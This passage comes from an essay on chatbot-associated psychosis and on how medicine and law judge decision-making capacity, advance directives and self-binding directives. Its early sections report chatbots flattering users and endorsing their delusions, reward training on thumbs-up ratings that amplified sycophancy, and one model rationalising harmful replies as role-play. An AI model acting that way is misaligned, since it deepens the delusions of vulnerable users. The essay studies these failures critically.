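The count of 28 is probably too low because it covers only patients whose clinicians wrote something down. Søren Østergaard, who worked on a similar Danish study that found 38 patients with possible harm, told PsyPost's *AI and mental health* that his team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, however, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

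Individual cases often have several possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also gone 36 hours without proper sleep and was taking a stimulant for attention deficit disorder. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

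### Counting users in crisis

Chatbot companies can see far more conversations than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of three problems.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users per million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
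| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

These figures date from October 2025, and both the models and the number of users have changed a lot since. They also don't measure harm from ChatGPT, because any very large group of people includes some who are psychotic or suicidal, whatever software they use.

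OpenAI detects these conversations with written guides to the signs of distress and automated tools that look for them. Detection is hard because such crises are rare. If 0.07% of users are in crisis, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else will flag about 14 people who are fine for every person in crisis it flags. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, and warns that small changes in method could change its estimates considerably. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

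OpenAI reported that after an update to GPT-5, 92% of the model's replies in difficult conversations about psychosis and other mental health problems complied with the company's guidelines, up from 27% before the update, according to its automated test. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller change, with 39% fewer undesirable replies about mental health and 52% fewer about suicide. The two comparisons use different baselines, but the clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on an automated grader. However, the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Neither comparison measured whether users got better.

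In a separate test, clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to 79 prompts based on symptoms of psychosis and 79 ordinary prompts, without knowing which version had written each one. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that the free version was about 26 times as likely to give an inappropriate reply to the psychotic prompts as to the ordinary ones. The risk was somewhat lower with GPT-5. The test used single messages, so it didn't measure how ChatGPT responds to delusions that build up over thousands of messages, as Brooks's did.

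### When approval becomes training data

A user's thumbs-up on a reply expresses a preference, which a company can use to train its next model. If the user is deluded and the reply agreed with the delusion, training on that approval makes the model more likely to agree with such beliefs. Another user with a similar belief then gets more encouragement, becomes more convinced and also approves.

Even a few such users can affect the result, because the reward function used in training scores a reply given the conversation that came before it. If ratings were spread like messages, only about 100 in a million would come from conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. But in conversations about being a chosen prophet, many of the people giving ratings believe that they are chosen prophets. If 90 of those 100 ratings favour a flattering reply over a sceptical one, fitting a Boltzmann model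 with $\beta = 1$ will give the flattering reply a reward that is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if 90 out of 100 psychiatrists had preferred that reply.

Real training is more complicated, because companies also pay people to compare replies, and the reward function is trained on other conversations too. Lowering $\beta$ for doubtful ratings, as Horter and colleagues did for biased ones, would reduce the damage, but someone must first identify them. Brooks's later complaint was much better evidence of what he wanted than any approval he might have given during the delusion, but a thumbs-down on one reply would have recorded almost none of its content.

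In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*). The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. This is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model flatter them, but not that deluded users' ratings in particular caused the flattery. Brooks's delusion developed in the month after the withdrawal, so removing that one update did not solve the problem.

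To test whether newer models do better, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave each model up to 20 messages at a time from real conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions. A language model then judged each model's next reply. The table shows the share of replies with "delusional" content, which includes endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious and overstating the chatbot's abilities.

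| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

OpenAI's models became worse and then much better. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 13% for GPT-4 Turbo. Progress elsewhere was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 produced relationship-building replies, such as declarations of affection, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% compared with 13.6%). All of these models now have successors that the study did not test.

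Longer conversations led to more delusional replies. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages of history raised the share of such replies by about 4 percentage points. The main test therefore probably understates the risk for someone like Brooks. It could also overstate the risk, because each model had to continue a conversation that had already become delusional with another chatbot, and a newer model might never have reached that point.

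### Harmless beliefs and wrong alarms

Most people with odd beliefs don't need a chatbot to intervene. Mild delusional experiences occur in the general population, according to the study of chat logs, and usually become a clinical problem only when something like isolation reinforces them. A system that tried to correct every belief it rated as false would spend much of its time arguing with people who don't need intervention, such as those who believe in astrology.

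The same words can mean different things. "I talked to my husband last night" might come from a widow who finds it comforting to speak to a photograph, a novelist trying out a line, a believer describing prayer, or someone who thinks their dead husband is sending messages through the television. When Moore and colleagues checked 133 messages that their program had marked as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. They had to revise the program several times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

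Systems also make the opposite mistake. In *DelusionEval*, one Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often justified harmful replies in its reasoning text by treating a sincere user's conversation as fiction or role-play. A conversation can also shift from fiction to sincere belief. One participant in the study of chat logs began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

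Refusing to talk can also do harm. Several users feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and Moore and colleagues thought this fear had fed delusions about AI developers. An abrupt refusal could seem to confirm the fear and drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to. No trial has measured how often this happens. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that some researchers see possible benefits of chatbots for people who hear voices, and do not recommend that these people avoid AI.

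Sheffield thinks acknowledging what patients are going through can help them start relying on their clinicians and families. OpenAI's example of a good reply takes a similar approach. A user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help to make it stop. The reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers ways to calm down and suggests contacting a friend or a doctor. It helps with the user's aim of feeling safe without accepting the belief about the aircraft. It ends with a question about which part is most frightening, so the user has a reason to keep talking.

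## How medicine and law judge decision-making capacity

Doctors regularly have to judge whether someone who is confused, drunk or deluded has decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An adult who has capacity can refuse treatment even if they will die as a result, and somebody else decides for an adult who lacks it. Doctors can tell little about capacity from the refusal alone, so they ask the patient how they reached the decision.

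### Four abilities

The most influential account comes from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who divided capacity into four abilities. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) explain in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* that a serious enough lack of any one of them can mean a patient is unable to decide. Suppose a surgeon advises four patients to have a gangrenous foot amputated, and each patient has trouble with a different ability.

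| Ability | What it requires | A patient who has trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Taking in the relevant information | However simply the surgeon puts it, he can't grasp that an infection in the foot could kill him |
| Appreciation | Accepting that the information applies to oneself | She can explain how gangrene kills people, but insists that her own black toes are only dirty |
| Reasoning | Weighing the options logically | He accepts that he will die without surgery, says he wants above all to live, and refuses without being able to connect the two |
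| Expressing a choice | Giving an answer that others can act on | She follows everything, but agrees to the operation and withdraws her agreement every few minutes |

The abilities are not fully separate. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) point out in *Broad concepts and messy realities* that someone who can't take in the information can't weigh it either. The first patient would therefore also fail at reasoning about his foot. The second patient is the easiest to misjudge, because she repeats the medical facts correctly.

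### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that a person has capacity unless it is established that they lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.

Capacity is also judged for a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to consent to an examination but unable to decide to leave the hospital, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *The Mental Capacity Act in Emergency Medicine Practice* (2017). Similarly, a drunk passenger might be able to choose between going to a bar and going home, but unable to decide to drive.

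The assessor asks whether the person has an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain and, if so, whether it makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. One such inability is enough for the person to lack capacity. *Problems of Control* reports that the judge Lady Hale has made clear that the effects of alcohol count as an impairment. "Use or weigh" has to cover most of what Grisso and Appelbaum call appreciation and reasoning.

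A person can have capacity without choosing freely. For example, a sober passenger who asks to go to the bar because someone is threatening them could easily pass the test, since it requires that an inability to decide come from an impairment.

A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks decision-making capacity. In the studies that *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* (Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla and colleagues, 2020) reviewed, more than 70% of outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder understood their treatment options. There is also some evidence that support helps people understand what they are deciding. *Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials* (Hostiuc, Rusu and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 studies of consent to research. With ordinary consent procedures, people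 with schizophrenia scored 4.4 points lower than others on a 26-point scale of understanding. The gap was 2.7 points with improved procedures, such as multimedia explanations, but only three studies tested these.

### A drunk man with a head injury

*Does Patient Autonomy Outweigh Duty to Treat?* (Marco, 2003) discusses a fictional American case. A police officer finds Scott Daley semi-conscious with a cut on his head and takes him to hospital. He seems slightly drunk but alert, and he correctly gives his name, the place and the date. Dr Avery finds a swelling at the back of his head and wants a CT scan to check for a skull fracture or bleeding inside the skull. Daley says he is fine, asks for aspirin and gets up to leave.

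His answers show that he knows where he is, but not that he understands what he is refusing. Avery needs him to say in his own words what the scan is for, what could happen if he goes home with a bleed, whether he thinks that could happen to him, and why he would still rather leave. If he says "I know I could die, and I'll take the chance", he might have capacity and be making an unwise choice. If he says "I can't be bleeding, because I'd see the blood", that would suggest he hasn't understood, and Avery should explain again more simply before drawing any conclusion about his capacity.

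A blood alcohol reading can't replace these questions. Marco calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for a judgement about capacity, though it can support one. Some doctors think any intoxication rules out capacity, while others assess each drunk patient individually. The second approach fits the English test better, because under that test a drunk person lacks capacity only if the alcohol has made them unable to decide. It also fits the experiments in which people well above the driving limit chose as consistently as sober people.

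Fluent speech can lead an assessor to overestimate a person's capacity. According to *Shades of grey*, hospital psychiatrists report that good verbal skills can hide serious impairment in people with alcohol-related brain damage.

If Daley lacks capacity, he may regain it by sobering up. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine tells staff to ask whether a patient is likely to regain capacity soon, whether the decision can wait, and whether they can treat the cause. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* lists low blood sugar and opioid overdose as causes that can be treated quickly, and says that ambulance crews must respect the patient's autonomy once capacity returns. Waiting for Daley to sober up is riskier, because a bleed could kill him first and can cause confusion that looks like drunkenness. Under the College's 2018 consent guidance, if staff can't find out what a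 patient wants in an emergency, they may give treatment that is immediately necessary to save life or prevent serious deterioration.

Daley refuses to answer detailed questions. Marco thinks it reasonable to keep him there, by restraint if necessary, until someone can finish the assessment, and notes that patients often become more cooperative when faced with restraint. That threat would spoil the evidence if Avery were trying to learn what Daley wants. It does less harm to evidence of his abilities, because a frightened man still can't explain a risk he doesn't understand. But Daley may be able to answer and unwilling to, so his silence is weak grounds for overturning a presumption of capacity. In England, staff who restrain a patient who lacks capacity must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to the patient, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and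 how serious that harm is.

Avery then writes down which decision she assessed, how she assessed it, what impairment she found, what she did to help Daley decide, and why she reached her conclusion. The Royal College suggests stating the conclusion "on the balance of probabilities", meaning it is more likely than not. If Daley has capacity, he can leave. His signature on a form would not be enough to show that he has it, since Marco regards an informed refusal as the whole process of assessing, explaining and recording.

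Borderline cases are common outside hospitals too. In *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel*, an ambulance worker describes patients who are almost too drunk to look after themselves. The crew may have to stand by while such a patient heads for the stairs, because only a fall would give them a good reason to take him to hospital.

### How far assessors agree

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) assesses the four abilities through an interview. The interviewer explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, with its risks and benefits, and asks the patient to describe them in their own words. The interviewer then asks whether the patient has any reason to doubt that this information applies to them, what they would choose, and how they reached that choice. Each ability gets its own score. A version for consent to research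 takes 20 to 30 minutes and gives up to 26 points for understanding, 6 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. Neither version has a pass mark, so someone still has to decide whether the person has capacity.

Without a shared method, doctors can disagree badly. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (1997), Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five physicians videotaped interviews with 29 patients and 16 healthy older people. The physicians agreed on 98% of their judgements about the healthy people but only 56% of those about the patients. Researchers usually correct such figures for luck by calculating kappa:

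$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the assessors agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each physician had found half of the patients capable, chance would produce 50% agreement, so 56% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.12. Marson and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.14.

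Agreement can be much better with a structured interview. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (2005), Ruth Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess the same 55 patients, using the MacCAT-T alongside an ordinary clinical interview. The interviewers' judgments agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The tool may not explain the whole difference, because people with mild Alzheimer's disease are often close to the borderline, where any method is less reliable.

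Doctors also overlook incapacity. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed studies that compared doctors' impressions with formal assessments, and found that doctors recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. When they judged that a patient lacked it, they were usually right. They may miss cases partly because, as Marco observes, they mostly question capacity when a patient refuses what they recommend, so a confused patient who agrees to everything can go unnoticed. A car that checked only surprising orders would likewise miss a confused person who gave ordinary ones.

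The studies of depression that Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed also suggest that structured tools identify incapacity more often than clinical impressions do. In one, assessors using the MacCAT-T judged that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. In another, physicians relying on their own impressions judged that one of 35 patients (2.9%) lacked it. The samples differed, so the method may explain only part of the gap.

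Better instruments have not fully resolved the difficulty of judging capacity. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) identified 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Most had some data on whether assessors agree, but often little other evidence of reliability. Researchers often checked an instrument against experts' opinions, which vary, or against a short test of memory and orientation that is not suited to measuring capacity.

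Kupsch and colleagues also examined whether five of the instruments would work for requests for assisted suicide. None would work without limitations or changes, because all five are designed for a person who has an illness and is choosing a treatment. A car's designer would have the same problem, since a passenger who wants to go to a bar has no diagnosis to acknowledge.

### Nine kinds of reason

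Judges have to explain their conclusions about capacity in writing, which makes their reasoning easier to study than a doctor's. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analyses 131 published judgments from England and Wales, nearly all from the Court of Protection, a specialist court for disputes about capacity. It sorts the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave into nine kinds.

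| Ability | Example of someone who lacked it |
|---|---|
| To grasp information | A woman could not link sex to pregnancy |
| To imagine | A woman struggled to picture herself living somewhere else |
| To remember | A man had no memory of signing two powers of attorney |
| To appreciate | A patient believed that "screen things" had put a tumour in her body to influence her doctors |
| To value or care | A woman's compulsion to avoid calories outweighed everything else |
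| To think without acting on impulse | A person with frontal lobe damage did not think decisions out |
| To reason | A woman became distressed and disengaged when asked to weigh the evidence |
| To give coherent reasons | A man could not explain why he wanted to live where he did |
| To express a stable preference | A person swung between opposing sterilisation and demanding it at once |

Appreciation came up most often. Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of passages and sometimes classified a reason differently (kappa = 0.63), even though they had helped to define the nine kinds.

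In 42% of the passages, judges gave a reason without linking it to any of the Act's criteria. When they did link one, they used "understand" very loosely. The same team, Kim and colleagues, found that for eight of the nine kinds of reason, "understand" was one of the two criteria linked most often. So one assessor could report that a forgetful patient fails to understand, while another could report that the same patient understands but fails to retain. The team proposes limiting "understand" to grasping information, and naming the specific problem whenever someone fails to "use or weigh" it.

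Published judgments are a poor guide to ordinary cases, because most assessments never reach a court. An earlier study by the same group looked at 40 disputes. Experts or other professionals disagreed with each other in 15, and the judge disagreed with the experts' shared view in another four. *Problems of Control* found only one reported case that considered alcohol dependence as possible grounds for incapacity. Cases of temporary drunkenness are even less likely to reach a judge, because the patient would be sober long before the hearing.

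### Higher stakes

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for capacity should rise with the risk of the choice, a proposal known as the sliding scale. In Marco's example, a doctor might apply a lower standard to a patient who refuses stitches for a small cut than to one who refuses admission for a heart attack.

Under a sliding scale, Daley could at the same moment have the capacity to accept a scan and lack the capacity to refuse it, because accepting is safe and refusing may be fatal. This seems odd, since both answers require him to understand the same facts. Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair argued that the scale lets the outcome of a decision influence the judgment of capacity. A doctor who dislikes the patient's answer can raise the standard until the patient fails, which defeats the purpose of a test that is supposed to allow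 unwise decisions. Risky decisions also aren't always harder to understand. For example, it is easy to understand that refusing a bandage for a severed artery is extremely dangerous.

Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry. They see a judgement of capacity as a way to balance respect for people's choices against protecting them from harm, and accepting and refusing carry different risks of harm. Part of their view survives if the stakes affect how sure the doctor must be, without changing how able the patient must be. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient has capacity, $A$ the cost of overriding someone who has it, and $H$ the cost of letting someone who lacks it come to harm. Following the patient's choice has the lower expected cost when

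$$q > \frac{H}{A + H}$$

With $A = 10$, $q$ must be above 0.09 for a small cut ($H = 1$) and above 0.9 for a possible brain bleed ($H = 90$). The patient's abilities are the same in both cases, and the threshold is higher for the brain bleed only because a mistake would do more harm.

English practice partly follows this reasoning. The Royal College advises a more formal assessment for more serious decisions, although the required probability stays at "more likely than not". If staff are in doubt and can't wait, it advises them to act to preserve life.

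But the outcome can still influence the assessment through $H$. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, the patient and the doctor disagree about whether death or the transfusion would be worse. A doctor who sets $H$ from a purely medical point of view has already assumed that death is worse.

### Judging how people decide without judging what they value

The Act's test is meant to assess how someone decides, not what they decide. Banner and Szmukler (2013) argue in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that assessors can't always separate the two. Many cases are clear. In a study that Szmukler worked on, 60% of the newly admitted psychiatric patients who lacked capacity plainly could not understand the treatment, retain the information or make a choice. The remaining cases are harder. A patient who believes that his doctors mean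 to harm him reasons logically when he refuses their medicine, so an assessor who thinks he lacks capacity must be judging his belief.

Depression also makes it difficult to leave values out of the assessment. The Royal College describes a man of 60 who has taken an overdose and refuses treatment. He understands that he may die, remembers what the staff tell him, and calmly says that he wants to be with his wife, who died a year ago. It suggests that this wish may dominate his mind so much that he can't weigh anything else, but admits that clinicians may reach different conclusions about him. Appelbaum and Loren Roth wrote that such refusals are hard to recognise because the patient's depression strikes other people as "Just the way I would think if it happened to me".

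Structured interviews may not detect some of the ways depression affects decisions. When Grisso and Appelbaum tested 92 inpatients with depression, 12% had impaired appreciation, 8% impaired reasoning and 5% impaired understanding, so most did well on every ability. The philosopher Carl Elliott argued that some depressed people fully appreciate a risk but don't care what happens to them. If he is right, an assessor who wants to protect them has to make the value judgement that a person can care too little about their own life.

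Anorexia raises the same question, but here the person cares too much about one thing. In one judgment that Kane and colleagues studied, a woman's need to avoid calories overrode every other consideration, and the court treated this as an inability to value what mattered. In another, a woman acknowledged her prognosis and chose to give it no weight, and the court treated this as a sign of capacity because the choice fitted her own values and outlook. Both women let one consideration settle the matter, but the cases differ in whether that consideration seemed to be the woman's own or a product of illness. Asking about pros and cons cannot reveal that difference.

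Banner and Szmukler's answer draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can understand other people only by assuming that their beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. Odd beliefs then stand out against a background of other beliefs that make sense. An assessor should therefore ask how an odd belief connects with the rest of the person's life before treating it as a symptom. For example, a woman with anorexia who believes that she is fat may connect this belief with others about self-control and self-worth, which the assessor needs to hear.

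Banner and Szmukler apply the idea to Mr Blythe, a composite of several real patients. He is a cautious 52-year-old financial adviser. Over three months he has started spending heavily, phoning clients at one in the morning with investment ideas and quarrelling with his family. He refuses psychiatric treatment because a stay in hospital would ruin his career. Each of his answers is reasonable by itself, and he admits that he could lose everything. But he can't explain why he is newly certain that he can pick winning investments, has no plan for failure even when the interviewer encourages him to think of one, and can't see that waking clients might drive them away. Banner and Szmukler think this may indicate that he lacks capacity, but they don't claim to settle the case.

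This method is more informative than a checklist, but it favours people who stay the same. Someone who undergoes a religious conversion or leaves a long marriage may also change abruptly and struggle to explain why. But a woman who has had anorexia since she was 14 may have built her whole outlook around it, so her beliefs could fit together very well. Banner and Szmukler accept that the assessor's perspective shapes the judgement, and suggest checking the judgement with colleagues, people who know the patient, or a court. Agreement among them would reduce the influence of one doctor's prejudices, but not of prejudices they all share.

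### Capacity and preference inference

A capacity assessor questions people about how they are deciding, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has only their choices as evidence. A car could easily ask such questions too. If it asks a passenger what they are doing tomorrow morning and they mention their early flight, they haven't forgotten it, so their request to go to the bar is better evidence of what they want. Interpreting the reply still requires some outside assumptions.

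The four abilities come in degrees, as Hindmarch and colleagues stress, but the final judgement of capacity is yes or no, because a hospital has to know whether to follow the patient's decision. IRL needs no such cut-off, since adjusting the rationality parameter $\beta$ models a person as more or less reliable.

It would be a mistake to infer a person's capacity from $\beta$, which measures how consistently they choose, or to infer $\beta$ from their capacity. A patient who always refuses food because he believes it is poisoned would get a high $\beta$ in a standard model, yet he may lack the capacity to refuse. A sober passenger who hardly cares which of two bars to visit may choose almost at random and still have full capacity. The behaviour of someone who lacks capacity can still be useful evidence. For example, a patient with advanced dementia who pulls away from a needle is showing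 that it hurts or frightens them.

The two approaches differ most on values. Of the nine kinds of reason, false beliefs, acting on impulse and unstable choices have counterparts in models of biased choosers. The inability to value or care has no obvious counterpart, because those models don't allow for a person's wants themselves to be impaired. A program observing a severely depressed patient could correctly infer that he has stopped caring whether he lives, but it would have no basis for treating this as a symptom.

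### Language models as assessors

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared the recommendations of three language models with those of a board of three medical specialists in 234 Turkish court cases. Each model received a written summary of each case and had to recommend full guardianship, one of three lesser or more specific measures, or no guardianship.

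Gemini 3 Pro matched the board in 86.3% of cases, and the differences between it, ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were not statistically significant. The models' kappas ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. A program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases.

The models did worst on cases where the person needed help because of old age, disability or serious illness and the board recommended a measure that the person must request. They identified only about 30% of these cases and usually recommended full guardianship instead, which would take away more of the person's rights than the board thought necessary. These errors were partly due to the test, since the summaries did not say whether the person had asked for help.

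In an earlier test of older models, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) used invented cases to ask three models 44 yes-or-no questions about patients' autonomy. Six were about capacity to consent. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attacks refuses to go to hospital, although he knows who and where he is. The models' agreement with the majority view of five physicians, measured by kappa, was 0, 0.14 and 0.32. It rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers revised the prompts until they could get no more answers to match the physicians'. They measured this agreement on the same 44 questions, so the models would probably do worse on new ones.

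In both studies, the models read descriptions that people had written. The Turkish summaries included findings from neurological and psychiatric examinations, so doctors had already done the questioning. An AI system in a car with a drunk passenger would have to decide what to ask, notice evasive or confused answers, and explain things again more simply. Neither study tested a model on these tasks.

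## Deciding for someone who cannot decide

When a patient lacks the capacity to make a decision, someone else has to make it. The patient may have written an advance directive while they still had capacity. Some directives only name a surrogate, the person who should decide. Others, often called living wills, state which treatments the patient would refuse. A surrogate without clear instructions can use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have if able, or can choose what is in the patient's best interests.

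According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual view in law and medical ethics puts advance directives first and substituted judgement second. Best interests apply only when nobody knows enough about the patient to say what they would have chosen. The order matters because the standards can lead to different decisions.

| Standard | What the surrogate knows | Decision |
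|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | At 70, she refused in writing any treatment to prolong her life once she no longer recognised her children | No antibiotics |
| Substituted judgement | At 75, after caring for a husband with dementia, she told her daughter that his last years at home were happy and only the hospital stays were cruel | Antibiotic tablets at home |
| Best interests | She enjoys music and company, and hospital treatment gives her the best chance of recovery | Hospital |

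English law reduces this conflict. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a written refusal stops being valid if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it, and her remark to her daughter might count. The Act also makes a person's past and present wishes part of deciding what is in her best interests, so her doctors would have to consider the remark in that decision too. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write a directive, and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

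### Margo and her earlier wishes

The conflict is sharpest when a patient is awake, content and no longer holds the view in the directive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, as "one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in Bae, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, 2018). Dworkin imagined that Margo had once signed a directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia. He concluded that if she now fell dangerously ill, her doctors should let her die.

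Dworkin began by distinguishing experiential interests from critical ones. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and they lapse when the feelings change. Giving an adult the doll they wanted at five, for example, does them no good. Critical interests concern what a person values, whether or not they are there to experience it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, his friends can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought Margo's wish not to spend the end of her life with dementia was a critical interest, and that it remained hers although she could no longer understand it. He also denied that her present wishes had the authority of autonomous ones, because she had lost the general ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she was. Losing the capacity to make one complicated decision would not, in his view, have removed that authority.

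Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a decision made today can change only the patient's present and future, so it should serve the interests the patient has today. She also suggested that dementia can change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive. In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, she added that many people take life as it comes and never think of it as a story that needs a fitting end. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia is like, and Margo can't revise hers now that she has experienced it.

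The argument about identity is the weakest of these because it doesn't reliably protect Margo. Buchanan and Brock held that if someone with dementia is no longer a person at all, her earlier self keeps something like a property right over what happens to her. Few people would be comfortable using that right to decide the care of a woman who enjoys her days.

Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) agreed with Dworkin that values carry more weight than passing desires, but denied that people with dementia always lose their values. She separated the ability to value something from the ability to work out how to act on it. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family even if she doesn't know what day it is. On her view, the woman's surrogate should then act on what she values now, even if she used to put independence above everything. This argument applies to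 Margo only if she still values something and doesn't just enjoy it. Seana Shiffrin's standard is easier to meet, since she thinks present wishes deserve protection as long as the person can make choices and control their own experience.

Dworkin's boat example shows that a past interest can still count, but not how much, because maintaining the boat doesn't harm the dead sailor, whereas Margo would die if her directive were honoured. Jaworska later made the related point, in unpublished work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a good life, whereas survival is vital to the woman living now.

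A self-driving car could face a milder version of this problem. Years ago, a passenger quarrelled with her brother over a matter of principle and told the car never to take her to his house. She now has dementia, has forgotten the quarrel and happily asks to visit him. On Dworkin's account, the old instruction might still express what matters most to her, while on Jaworska's, her affection for her brother should decide. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* also favours the visit, arguing that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires a person still has. This passenger no longer wants to avoid her brother, whereas a passenger who was merely asleep would still want to get home.

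### Asking to be overruled

People with bipolar disorder can go through a similar conflict many times and recover in between, so they can say which self they want others to listen to. Some ask for a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song, and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person and a member of the treatment team sign the directive, and the person can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for.

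Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that making an advance directive can be the most rational choice for someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage. By the time doctors can easily show that a manic patient lacks capacity, the patient may have lost their savings or their marriage. A directive therefore has to take effect early in an episode to be useful, but the patient may still be able to decide at that point.

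*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises this objection for a condition whose patients are most likely competent when doctors overrule them. The same problem would arise for a passenger who tells the car at six o'clock to refuse any request to go to a bar after midnight. At midnight the passenger may have had two drinks and still be competent to change the plan. The car would then be enforcing one competent choice over another, and it is not obvious that the earlier one should win just because it came first.

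In the British online survey behind *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views endorsed self-binding directives, and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill, while some opponents said that their thinking during episodes was valid. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all patients, and endorsing a directive is easier than living under one. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people complete one and that doctors rarely use them to justify compulsory care.

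The main randomised trials tested plans that were not binding. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition. Over a year, 27% of those who could write a directive with a peer worker's help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. In England, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested jointly written crisis plans among 569 people and found almost no difference in compulsory admissions (18% compared with 20%), though clinicians often put little effort into the plans. Good planning may therefore reduce compulsion, but neither trial can show whether people do better when they authorise compulsion in advance.

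### How well surrogates predict

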